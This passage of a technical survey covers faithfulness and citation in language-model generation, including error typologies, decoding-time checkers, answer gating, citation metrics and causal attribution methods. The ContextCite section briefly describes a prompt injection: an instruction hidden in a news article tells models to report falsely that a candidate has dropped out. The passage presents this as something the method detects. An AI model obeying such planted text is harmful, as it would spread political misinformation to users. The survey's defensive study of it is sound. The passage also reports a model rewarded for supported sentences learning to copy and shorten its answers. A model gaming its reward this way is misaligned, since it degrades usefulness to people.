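|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

False facts lowered the average by 0.049 points. The difference is statistically reliable but very small, and it may come from the judge, Kimi K3, rather than the writing models. Kochelka and colleagues rated 648 of the texts themselves, and Kimi K3's ratings were higher than theirs by 0.35 points on true facts and 0.16 on false ones. This bias in favour of true facts is several times larger than the measured difference. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, false facts lowered the average by 0.177 points. Its ratings agreed less well with the human ones, and without that comparison, its result would have looked like clear evidence that disbelief causes errors.

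Scores depended far more on the language than on whether the facts were true. The average was 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian. The small models scored only 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, often because they failed to write in it.

The two studies may differ partly because a model's training data covers Oscar Wilde well but may include too little about a Slovak national park for the model to distinguish true facts from false ones. When Kochelka and colleagues had the models label each set as true, false or fictional, the best was right 54% of the time, and guessing would give 33%. KARLA's swapped-facts test also suggests that familiarity matters, since the ordinary model had the most trouble with the best-known entities. But ignorance can't explain the whole difference, because sets that the large models themselves labelled false scored 4.92, against 4.94 for those they labelled true. The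 newer models also had to write only a sentence or two, instead of a biography with about 20 claims.

In individual texts, models still override the facts they are given. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the historical date, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. More forceful wording evidently doesn't reliably fix this. Kochelka and colleagues tried a stronger prompt that told the models to treat every triple as authoritative and correct nothing, but nearly half of the texts were unchanged and the average score fell by 0.012. For Llama 4 Scout, it fell by 0.188.

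### Errors by type

A few triples make a short text. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used larger records from five public sources, including five-day weather forecasts and mobile phone specifications. They cite a 2024 study by Kasner and Dušek in which 76 to 86% of texts from several open models with 7 billion weights contained at least one error on this kind of data. Their own table counts errors per text, with GPT-5.1 as the judge:

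| System | Wikidata entries | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on the fine-tuned 32B model's texts | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

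Omissions don't count as errors here. The judge sorts errors into four types, and its prompt illustrates all four with one short text. The data list a woman's occupation as television actor and her date of birth as 18 January 1981. The text gives her birth year as 1991, describes her as someone who "used to be a popular Indian television actor", and ends with a remark about where the data came from.

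- The year 1991 is *incorrect* because it contradicts the data.
- "Popular" and "Indian" are *not checkable*, since the data neither support nor contradict them.
- "Used to be" is *misleading*, because it suggests that the actor is no longer alive.
- The last sentence is superfluous, which falls under *other*, along with bad grammar and repetition.

Song and colleagues use this text to instruct the judge. It is not something that one of the tested models wrote.

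Training reduced some types of error much more than others. The untrained 1.7-billion model made 0.53 uncheckable statements per text, and the version trained on the larger model's texts made 0.05. But the trained version still made 1.13 incorrect statements per text, compared with between 0.14 and 0.50 for the three large models. It had largely stopped adding material but still misreported the data. For example, a published forecast from another small model trained in the same way gives 7.46°C and overcast clouds for 4 January, but in the data those values belong to 6 p.m. on 3 January.

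To look more closely at the types, Song and colleagues had two models mark the errors in 240 texts, which three researchers also marked. Because they chose the records so that every type would appear, these counts do not show how common each type normally is. The last column shows how well the researchers agreed on the average number of errors in each system's texts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

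| Type | Errors marked by GPT-5.1 | Errors marked by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement among researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 284 | 371 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 80 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 35 | 95 | −0.07 |
| Other | 53 | 75 | 0.87 |

The researchers agreed well about which systems contradicted the data, but not at all about which ones produced misleading text. The two models agreed better on the second question. Their average counts of misleading statements for each system had a correlation of 0.78 in the full test, but the counts could differ widely. In the 48 weather forecasts among the 240 texts, GPT-5.1 marked 7 misleading phrases and Gemini marked 57. A low count from a single judge is therefore weak evidence that a text doesn't mislead.

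### Checking each continuation

A prompt gives its instructions before the writing starts, whereas a checker can act at every step. Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023), in *Think While You Write*, built an early checker of this kind, called TWEAK, for small models that describe triples. As in the calendar system, software keeps several partial texts at once, but TWEAK changes how it ranks them:

1. The model quickly drafts the rest of each partial text, to show where it is heading.
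2. A checking model scores how well the triples support the text so far and the drafted continuation.
3. Software combines these scores with the probability of the text and keeps the partial texts with the highest totals.

score = log p(text so far) + α × [w × support(text so far) + (1 − w) × support(continuation)]

The setting α determines how much support counts compared with probability. The weight w grows as the text gets longer, because the first few words of a sentence contain little for the checker to assess.

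Qiu and colleagues first used a general entailment model as the checker, then trained their own on correct and altered descriptions. In one altered description, Dublin is Ireland's capital, whereas the triple lists it as the country's largest city. The altered statement is true, but the checker learns to mark it as unsupported, consistent with the strict definition used here.

On WebNLG, the paper's own checker raised an automatic faithfulness score from 28.9 to 31.3 for one model and from 31.3 to 33.3 for another. When people compared the second model's texts with and without the checker and saw a difference, they preferred the checked version 59% of the time for faithfulness but only 46% of the time for readability. On unfamiliar data, the general entailment model produced larger gains in faithfulness but sharply lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. In the most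 extreme case, the faithfulness score doubled from 14.7 to 29.6, while BLEU fell from 37.3 to 11.5.

The TWEAK paper's summary makes this trade-off look better than it was. It reports an average gain of 7.17 points in faithfulness on unfamiliar data and a loss of 0.32 in another measure of quality, but these figures come from different versions of TWEAK. The versions with the largest gains in faithfulness lost about 2.3 points on the quality measure.

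TWEAK makes unsupported text less likely but doesn't forbid it. If all the partial texts contain an unsupported claim, TWEAK still has to keep some of them. A very probable false continuation can also outrank a supported but awkward one.

### Checking the answer before release

The *Licensing Oracle*, which Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, describe, can withhold an answer altogether. Its fact store is a *knowledge graph*, a database of triples, here about American rivers:

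1. Software finds the triples related to a question and adds them to the prompt.
2. The model writes an answer.
3. A program turns the statements in the answer into triples.
4. Software looks for each triple in the graph and tests it against rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth.
5. If every triple passes, the reader sees the answer. If any triple fails, the reader sees "I don't know".

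The Licensing Oracle answered 89.1% of the river questions correctly, about the same as ordinary retrieval (89.5%). But it gave no false answers to questions that the graph couldn't support, whereas ordinary retrieval had no way to decline and gave wrong answers. Results for 595 questions about philosophers were nearly identical.

These perfect scores follow largely from the design, because the evaluation assumes that step 3 never makes a mistake. In practice, the program could miss a false statement, or turn it into a different triple that happens to be in the graph. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge this. They also ran each test only once.

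The rules in step 4 check only triples that are already in the graph, so they can catch only errors in the graph itself. They rejected just half of the claims that broke a rule. This weakness matters because a language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's river data.

The check can also block true statements. It tests triples one at a time and can't combine them, so if Norvale's record were the graph, "passenger numbers rose by 5%" would fail, and a longer answer containing it would be blocked too. Wording that doesn't become a triple passes unchecked. "Norvale enjoyed a strong 2025, carrying 1.26 million passengers" might produce only the passenger figure, which is in the record, but the reader would still see "strong". Even an accurate program could reduce "used to be a television actor" to a name and an occupation, which both match the data, and leave "used to be" unchecked.

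## Linking spans of free text to their sources

The Licensing Oracle determines for the reader whether an answer is fit to show. Another option is to show the answer with its evidence and let the reader check it. *Span-level attribution* links a stretch of output, usually a sentence, to the passage or field that supports it. It is the fallback for prose that isn't built from slots. Software can track which field filled a slot, but in free prose a model or a separate program has to work out which source, if any, supports each sentence. As with quotations inserted by pointer, a sentence can be false even when its link is genuine.

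### The "according to" test

The standard test of a link, described in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), is whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. If so, the statement is *attributable* to the source. The test does not assess whether the statement is true or whether the source is reliable.

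Many sentences need rewording before anyone can test them against a source. In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The test applies to a full version of this reply: "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The source doesn't state his age, but it gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). A reader can work out his age from these, so the reply passes.

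Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators whether they understood each output before showing them the source, because the source could help them fill in gaps. Five people judged each example, since some cases depend on background knowledge. For instance, a source may give the running times of three films, which add up to 558 minutes. "The full run-time of the trilogy is 558 minutes" follows from the source only if the reader knows that those films make up *The Lord of the Rings* and assumes that all three figures refer to the cinema versions.

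### Citation recall and precision

To score a whole answer, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

They count every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A citation counts towards precision if it fully supports its statement. A citation that supports only part of the statement also counts if the citations fully support it together but none does alone.

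Suppose a model has three documents about Norvale. Document A is an annual report with both passenger totals, B is a notice of the 4% fare rise, and C is a timetable. The model writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Cited | Supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvale carried 1.26 million passengers in 2025. | A, C | Yes, by A | 1 of 2 |
| Passenger numbers rose by 5% and fares by 4%. | A, B | Yes, by A and B together | 2 of 2 |
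| Travellers enjoyed the new summer sailings. | Nothing | No | None to count |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. Their harmonic mean, citation F1, is 71%. Adding ten sentences without citations would lower recall to 15% but leave precision at 75%, so neither number is very informative on its own.

Even combined, measures of citation quality can give a useless answer a high score. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) point out that a system could copy out the top search result, cite it and get an almost perfect score. Their benchmark, ALCE, therefore also measures fluency and correctness. In place of human judges, it uses an entailment model to predict whether the cited passages, joined together, entail the sentence that cites them.

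Liu and colleagues had people apply the two measures to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. These figures are now out of date because the models and products have changed a great deal.

### Choosing the source before writing

One way to know where a sentence came from is to pick its source first. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, did this in three steps that resemble the early pipelines of content selection, sentence planning and realisation:

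1. The model copies out relevant spans from the documents, which may be shorter than a sentence. Software searches the documents for each span and drops any that it can't find.
2. The model sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence it will write, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes a sentence from each group, taking into account the sentences before it. The spans in the group become the sentence's citation.

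The human evaluation used a version that combines the second and third steps in one prompt. It compared this version with the ALCE method, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both systems used a Gemini model that is now several generations old.

| Task | What the model cited | Tokens cited per sentence | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Whole documents | 2,153 | 87.6% |
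| Answering questions | Selected spans | 48 | 94.4% |
| Summarising several documents | Whole documents | 844 | 89.3% |
| Summarising several documents | Selected spans | 75 | 79.9% |

The lower score on summaries matters less than it might seem, because a whole document is likely to support almost anything the model took from it. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that annotators had rejected. The spans partly supported about 42% of them, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the span or in the next one.

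The third step probably explains this. The prompt marks the selected spans inside the documents, so the model can still use the text around them. This is soft separation, because the selection guides the writing but doesn't limit it to the selected spans.

### Citing during or after writing

The simplest method is to number the passages and tell the model to cite them as it writes. When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT five 100-word passages and two sample answers, it reached 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision on ambiguous factual questions. On open-ended "why" and "how" questions, answers from even the best models of 2023 lacked complete citation support about half the time. A model generates citations the same way it generates other text, so it can produce the wrong passage number.

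Generating four answers and keeping the one with the highest automatic recall raised the scores on factual questions to 84.8% and 81.6%. Some of that gain comes from selecting on recall, which is itself one of the two scores, but human judges also rated the citations more highly.

Gao and colleagues also tried adding citations after the answer was written. ChatGPT answered without source passages, and software then linked each sentence to the passage that matched it best. The answers were nearly as correct as before, but citation recall and precision were both only 26.7%. A passage can closely match a sentence without supporting it, as when "Norvale's passenger numbers fell" is linked to a passage reporting that they rose.

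A later comparison favours citing afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, tested four methods of each kind, nearly all with the same small Llama model. They scored the citations against a fixed list of correct ones for each question. In this table, "agreement" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall against that list, and "found" is the share of listed citations that appeared in the answer:

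| Test | Agreement, citing during | Agreement, citing after | Found, citing during | Found, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 26% | 97% | 99% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 94% | 75% | 27% | 74% |

Citing afterwards found more of the listed sources in every test, though the difference was tiny on scientific papers. Citing while writing scored clearly higher on agreement only in the claim-checking test, and the figures for that test are puzzling. If a system finds 27% of the listed citations, its recall is 27% and the harmonic mean of its precision and recall can't exceed 43%, yet the paper reports 94%. The paper defines "recall" and "coverage" (its name for the share found) in almost the same words, so they must differ in a way it doesn't explain.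 The scores also count a citation as wrong if it isn't on the list, even if it supports the claim.

The human ratings are more useful here because they measure whether the evidence supported every claim in an output. Two librarians with experience of checking AI citations judged that it did in 78% of outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses such as medicine and law. But there were differences besides timing. Their most advanced method of citing afterwards searches repeatedly and verifies each citation, while Gao and colleagues took the nearest match. In some tests, access to a search engine mattered more than timing. On FEVER, it raised agreement for citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

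### Support and cause

A citation added after a model writes a sentence may support that sentence even if the model wrote it from memory. The reader can still verify the sentence, but the citation doesn't show how the model arrived at it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it.

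A source can cause a statement without supporting it, and the reverse is also possible. If a model misreads Norvale's totals and writes "passenger numbers grew by 6%", the totals caused the statement but don't support it. If the model reproduces the 1.26 million figure from its training data, the annual report supports the statement but may not have influenced it.

ContextCite finds causes by removing text and measuring what happens:

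1. Software divides the documents in the prompt into sentences.
2. It removes a random selection of them and computes how probable the model now finds the statement it originally wrote. The model doesn't write anything new.
3. It repeats this with other random selections, for example 32 times.
4. It fits a simple equation that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.

The equation is

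log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where p is the probability of the statement, and vⱼ is 1 if sentence j was present and 0 if it was not. The weight wⱼ is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, that mattered most.

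Such scores can reveal text that influenced an answer but provides no evidence for it. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a news article telling models to report that a candidate has dropped out of an election. ContextCite ranked planted instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. The scores can also help a model judge whether its own answers are correct. Llama 3 8B did this better when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole context.

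Removing one sentence at a time is simpler than ContextCite's method, but it can miss the sentences that led to an answer. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that states twice that Dispur is the capital of Assam. Removing either sentence leaves the other, so the answer stays just as probable and neither appears to matter. ContextCite removes random sets of sentences, which sometimes include both, so it can detect their effect.

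### Training on the effect of removal

ContextCite needs many extra calculations for every statement. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, instead trained a model to write better citations, using removal to tell good ones from bad. For a statement r, a full context C and cited sentences E, they compute:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

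reward = drop + hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

A large drop means the cited sentences were necessary for the model to produce the statement, and a high hold means they were sufficient. Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.5 with the full context, 0.4 with only the cited sentences and 0.01 without them. The drop is 3.91, the hold is −0.22 and the reward is 3.69. If the model had cited irrelevant sentences, removing them would barely change the probability and keeping only those sentences would lower it sharply, so the reward would be negative.

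Chuang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that already cited sentences. For each statement, the model proposed ten sets of citations, and software kept the set with the highest reward. They then trained the model on about 2,000 answers to prefer these citations to its original ones. This stage required no human labeling.

| Version | Average citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.8 |
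| Best of ten sets of citations | 77.5 |
| Trained model | 77.9 |
| Trained model, best of ten | 79.1 |

The improved citations were slightly longer, so the model could easily have learned to cite more text rather than better text. To prevent this, software padded the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences. Without the padding, citations in one test grew from 106 to 153 tokens and F1 fell from 71.5 to 60.5, below the starting model's 64.1.

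The reward measures whether the cited text caused the model to write a statement, while GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supports it. The improvement is therefore evidence that cause and support usually coincide when a model answers from documents, but they can differ in a particular sentence. For example, if the model misreads the passenger totals and writes "grew by 6%", citing those totals could earn a high reward even though they contradict the claim.

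The reward is also higher for citing both sentences about Dispur, since removing only one changes little. Chen and colleagues consider the second citation redundant because a reader needs only one, but a developer tracing the model's behaviour might want both.

### How much text to cite

Chen and colleagues argue that a sentence is often the wrong unit for a citation. In their example, the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The source sentence begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981, the reef faces threats" and goes on to mention climate change and pollution. The part about threats is irrelevant to the question, and the sentence doesn't name the reef. They would cite only the opening phrase and the earlier clause that names the reef.

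They marked up 800 examples in this way and trained small models on some of them and on examples written by other models. After training, the overlap between the words Qwen2.5 7B cited and those the annotators had chosen rose from 0.46 to 0.73. A Llama model scored 0.65, compared with 0.53 for one trained to cite whole sentences, though that model had learned a different standard. A model can therefore learn this style of citation, but they did not test whether readers find it easier to use.

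Another solution is to cite more text. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered 585 questions, citing blocks as they generated their answers. The input always included the whole document, so only the block size changed.

In one example, the answer describes a relationship involving Alberic III. One sentence of the source names him, but the relationship is clear only when that sentence is read with the ones around it. When each sentence was a separate block, the model cited only the sentence with his name, which did not support the answer, even though the answer was correct. With larger blocks, a single block contained all the necessary sentences, so citing that block supported the answer.

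Wang and colleagues compared statements that cited similar numbers of sentences, so that large blocks would not score better merely for containing more text. In all 16 combinations of model and amount of text, at least one larger size did better than the smallest available blocks. The best size raised citation F1 by 2 to 97%, with a median of 40%, and was usually four or eight sentences, about a paragraph. Across all the statements, choosing the size with the best citations changed answer correctness by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

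Small blocks scored 0.393, about half of the best score of 0.773, and the 97% is the increase from the first score to the second. The smallest blocks compared were two sentences long for statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, and four sentences long for statements that cited more.

The comparison may also exaggerate the gain, because a block counts as relevant if any sentence in it is, which makes high precision easier to achieve with larger blocks. For the largest model, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence blocks to 0.85 with sixteen-sentence ones. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which considers all the cited text together, usually fell at the largest block size, and that lenient scoring can't explain a fall. This is a good argument against very large blocks, but it doesn't establish how much of the gain from medium-sized ones is real.

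Matching the amount of cited text creates a different problem. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences, the comparison was between 339 statements that cited about ten separate sentences each and 1,077 that cited a single block of eight. A statement that draws on ten separate sentences is probably harder to support in the first place.

Another of their experiments avoids this mismatch. They chose the best block size for each of four datasets using half of the questions, then applied it to the other half. F1 was 16 to 30% higher than with single sentences. This is a more realistic estimate of what a developer could gain, although the lenient scoring and the extra text may still account for some of the increase.

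Block size can change which model scores higher. On statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.536 and the 120-billion-parameter model 0.393 with blocks of two sentences. With blocks of four, the smaller model scored 0.547 and the larger one 0.694.

### What a correct link leaves unchecked

The "according to" test compares the conditions under which the statement and the source would be true. "Fares rose by only 4%" and "fares rose by a full 4%" are therefore equally attributable to Norvale's record, although they suggest opposite judgements. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to reject misleading wording and missing context, but their formal definition has no rule for recognising either. Automatic entailment checkers also have trouble with what a sentence presupposes.

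Precision and recall also score each sentence separately, so they can't detect a misleading selection of facts. In the brain-imaging example, a sentence that reported the 10,041 differences and linked to the right result would count as fully supported, even if the answer never mentioned that only 8 survived adjustment. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes checking whether an answer preserves important relationships, like the one between these two numbers, as well as whether its citations support its words. So far, its tests show only that the software follows its own rules. Testing whether it finds real omissions would require answers labelled by people.

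When a sentence cites several sources, the model may have drawn the connection between them itself. For example, if one document reports Norvale's fare rise and another reports its passenger totals, the sentence "Higher fares did not put travellers off" draws on both, but the claim appears in neither. A judge who reads the two passages together may accept it because each half looks familiar. The measures also cover only the passages that the model cited, so the score doesn't drop if the model leaves out another document in the prompt that gives a different passenger total.

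Finally, a sentence may have no citation. Benchmark recall scores penalise this, but someone reading a single answer sees no score and may assume that a nearby citation covers the sentence. When Slobodkin and colleagues had Gemini answer questions and cite whole documents, about 27% of its sentences had no citation. Selecting spans first and writing each sentence from a group of them reduced that to zero, but annotators still found sentences with details that the spans did not contain.

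## Costs in fluency, usefulness and coverage

Choosing the source first gives every sentence a citation but restricts what the sentence can express. A system that can only copy can't shorten a long passage, simplify it for a child or draw a conclusion from two documents. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) measured these drawbacks in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* by having people rate answers that followed their sources to varying degrees. The models they tested are now old, but the study covers a wider range of outputs than the newer work discussed below.

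### From copied text to free writing

The study defines five kinds of output by how each sentence relates to the passages it cites. Suppose Norvale's annual report contains the sentences "We carried 1.26 million passengers in 2025" and "The total for 2024 was 1.20 million", and a user asks whether passenger numbers grew:

| Kind of output | What it may do | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted | List the passages | The two sentences, one below the other |
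| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few other words | Norvale reports, "We carried 1.26 million passengers in 2025", and adds, "The total for 2024 was 1.20 million." |
| Paraphrased | Reword the passages but keep all their information | Norvale carried 1.20 million passengers in 2024 and 1.26 million in 2025. |
| Entailed | Leave things out and draw conclusions, but add nothing | Yes, passenger numbers grew by 5%. |
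| Abstractive | Add claims that have no source | Yes, they grew by 5% as tourism recovered. |

A paraphrase and its source entail each other. An entailed sentence follows from its source, but the source doesn't follow from the sentence.

Worledge and colleagues used one system for each kind. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each quoted answer from the source passages, and software kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote that version to produce the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources and Google's Vertex software looked for citations afterwards. The seventh was the public version of Google's Gemini in August and September 2024.

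The 480 questions came from four groups: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that needed facts from several documents, and health questions. Thirty-one annotators rated fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3 and checked the citations. The study also recorded how long they took to check each sentence.

| System | Average words | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Citations per cited sentence |
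|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 236 | All, by design | Not applicable |
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, citations added later | 34 | 43% | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 1.00 |

The most abstractive systems were perceived as up to 200% more useful than the most extractive ones. However, their share of properly cited sentences was up to 50% lower, and their sentences took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones.

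On a scale from 1 to 3, a rise of 200% would mean going from the lowest possible average to the highest, so the percentage probably comes from rescaled ratings and doesn't mean that people found the answers three times as useful. The largest fall in support comes from the system that wrote first and looked for citations later. Among the four systems that worked from the same quotations, support fell only from 90% to 76%, even though the last of them had instructions to add information. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from writing before looking for citations rather than from rewording.

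Checking took longer when the wording was freer, even for sentences that their citations fully supported. Paraphrasing a quotation added over 40% to the checking time. But these times are per sentence, and entailed answers were only slightly more than half as long, in words, as quoted ones, so the difference for a whole answer may be smaller.

### Fluency returns before usefulness

Putting quotations into one connected answer recovered much of the fluency that a list of passages lacks, and paraphrasing recovered most of the rest. Of the quoted answers that fell short of the top fluency score, 91% had a paraphrased version that reached it. The corresponding figures for usefulness were 65% for paraphrased versions and 90% for entailed versions.

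The difference arises because a paraphrase has to keep everything in the quotation. Among the quoted answers that scored below the top for usefulness, 80% of those to health questions were too long, 72% of those meant for a third-grader had an unsuitable style, and 53% of those to questions that needed several documents gave the evidence without the conclusion. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer described both films and both directors, while the entailed answer began with "No".

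The same freedom allows unsupported claims. In one of the paper's examples of a useful simplification, the entailed answer explains the Episcopal Church to a child and ends with the claim that its members "work together to make sure everyone agrees". The cited passage mentions only an emphasis on shared authority, which does not require everyone to agree.

Enforcing exact quotations need not reduce fluency much. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) let a model write freely until it opened a square bracket. Software then allowed it only to continue a passage from the source word for word or close the bracket. With three small models, 98 to 100% of the quotations were exact, whereas a system that left the copying to the model fell as low as 37% in one test. Average overlap with reference answers changed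 by at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rose for one model. The main drawback was that answers took about twice as long. Placeholders have had worse effects on the text. SymGen's basketball summaries became less like human-written ones, and the masked customer service replies left out nearly all the facts.

### Rule-based text beside free text

People who compared rule-based text with a model's free writing found little difference in fluency. In the two studies of Python programs written by language models, specialists marked the programs' outputs as disfluent slightly less often than Llama's own texts, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

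That result may not extend to unfamiliar data. The specialists in the later study saw only WebNLG texts. On those texts, Lango and Dušek's automatic judge also found little difference, rating 73% of the program's outputs and 75% of Llama's as grammatical. On a newer set of true facts, the figures were 73% and 98%. The judge was itself a Llama model and may have favoured Llama's writing, but the programs also had trouble with unfamiliar date formats. In both studies, the specialists answered yes-or-no questions about faults and did not choose which text they would rather read, so their answers don't show whether a text was dull.

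Current models have little room to improve in fluency when they write short descriptions of facts. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) found that fluency scores differed more between its two AI judges than between the six systems tested. Faithfulness still varied, with the judges marking 2 to 10% of outputs from four prompted models as unfaithful and 12 to 23% from two fine-tuned ones. The figures for the prompted models may be too low. People identified nine unfaithful outputs from one of these models, Nemotron-3-Ultra, of which one judge had caught one and the other had caught none.

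### Which output suits which task

Worledge and colleagues recommend extracted or quoted text when mistakes are serious and the source is already readable, as when a lawyer searches for relevant documents. They recommend paraphrased or entailed text when the reader needs the material in another form, such as a medical record in plain language. Abstractive text suits low-stakes work such as brainstorming. The medical record is the hardest case because the patient needs the rewording but may be unable to check it.

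A system could also quote the claims that matter most and write the rest of the answer freely, but quotations still need their context. For example, one answer quoted word for word from its cited source that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The source was an exam question that listed this among several statements and asked which were correct.

### Citations and training since 2024

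Citations have probably improved since that study. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, drawn from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites an analysis of 98,020 claims, about 11% of which were insufficiently supported. These figures are hard to compare with Gemini's 17% because most of Gemini's unsupported sentences had no citation.

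Training a model to keep to its sources can make its answers worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the source passages supported. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check, so the model learned to copy and write less:

| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied | Answer length | Questions declined | Score for correct answers |
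|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 words | 6% | 45.5 |
| Reward for support | 99% | 73% | 14 words | 0% | 27.6 |
| Reward for support, penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 words | 65% | 20.2 |

The penalty stopped the copying, but the model then declined most questions. Pham and colleagues' own method gives credit only to sentences that the passages support, that the model has not copied and that add something to the question. Across five sets of questions, this raised the average number of supported sentences in the model's own words from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer, with slightly longer answers and less copying. In a human check of a Llama model with the same training, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. The trade-off therefore isn't fixed, but the trained models were also less likely to decline questions that their passages could not answer, which is a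 serious drawback for a system that depends on its sources.

Shortening documents before the model reads them creates a similar choice. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026), citations scored 0.86 for precision against AI-written summaries of the sources but only 0.12 against the sources themselves. Selecting original sentences instead gave a precision of 0.49, but the answers became less accurate as the selection got smaller. An automatic checker produced these scores, and it may have missed some links from summaries back to sources.

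### Three gaps in coverage

Coverage is the share of what a user needs said that a system can say from its fact store. A question can fall outside the store for three reasons:

| Gap | Question about Norvale | Why the record cannot answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is absent | How many passengers did Norvale carry in 2023? | It holds annual totals, but only for 2024 and 2025. |
| No field exists for that kind of fact | How many sailings left on time? | It has nowhere to store punctuality. |
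| The answer needs a comparison, cause or judgement across facts | Did the fare rise put travellers off? | It holds fares and passengers, but nothing about how one affected the other. |

Often the collection lacks the value a query needs, which is the main reason most of DataGemma's queries returned nothing. Adding the value fixes this. But a fact can also be in the collection and not reach the model. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small research system cited only about 40% of the evidence it needed because its search missed the rest. Its "trustworthy coverage", which multiplies that share by the share of cited claims that their sources support, was about 22%. If the sources had supported every cited claim, it would still have been only about 40%.

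Adding a missing field, such as punctuality, takes more work because someone has to define it, collect the data for every year and write a template or rule for it. KARLA uses a closed list of relations, so its model would also need further training.

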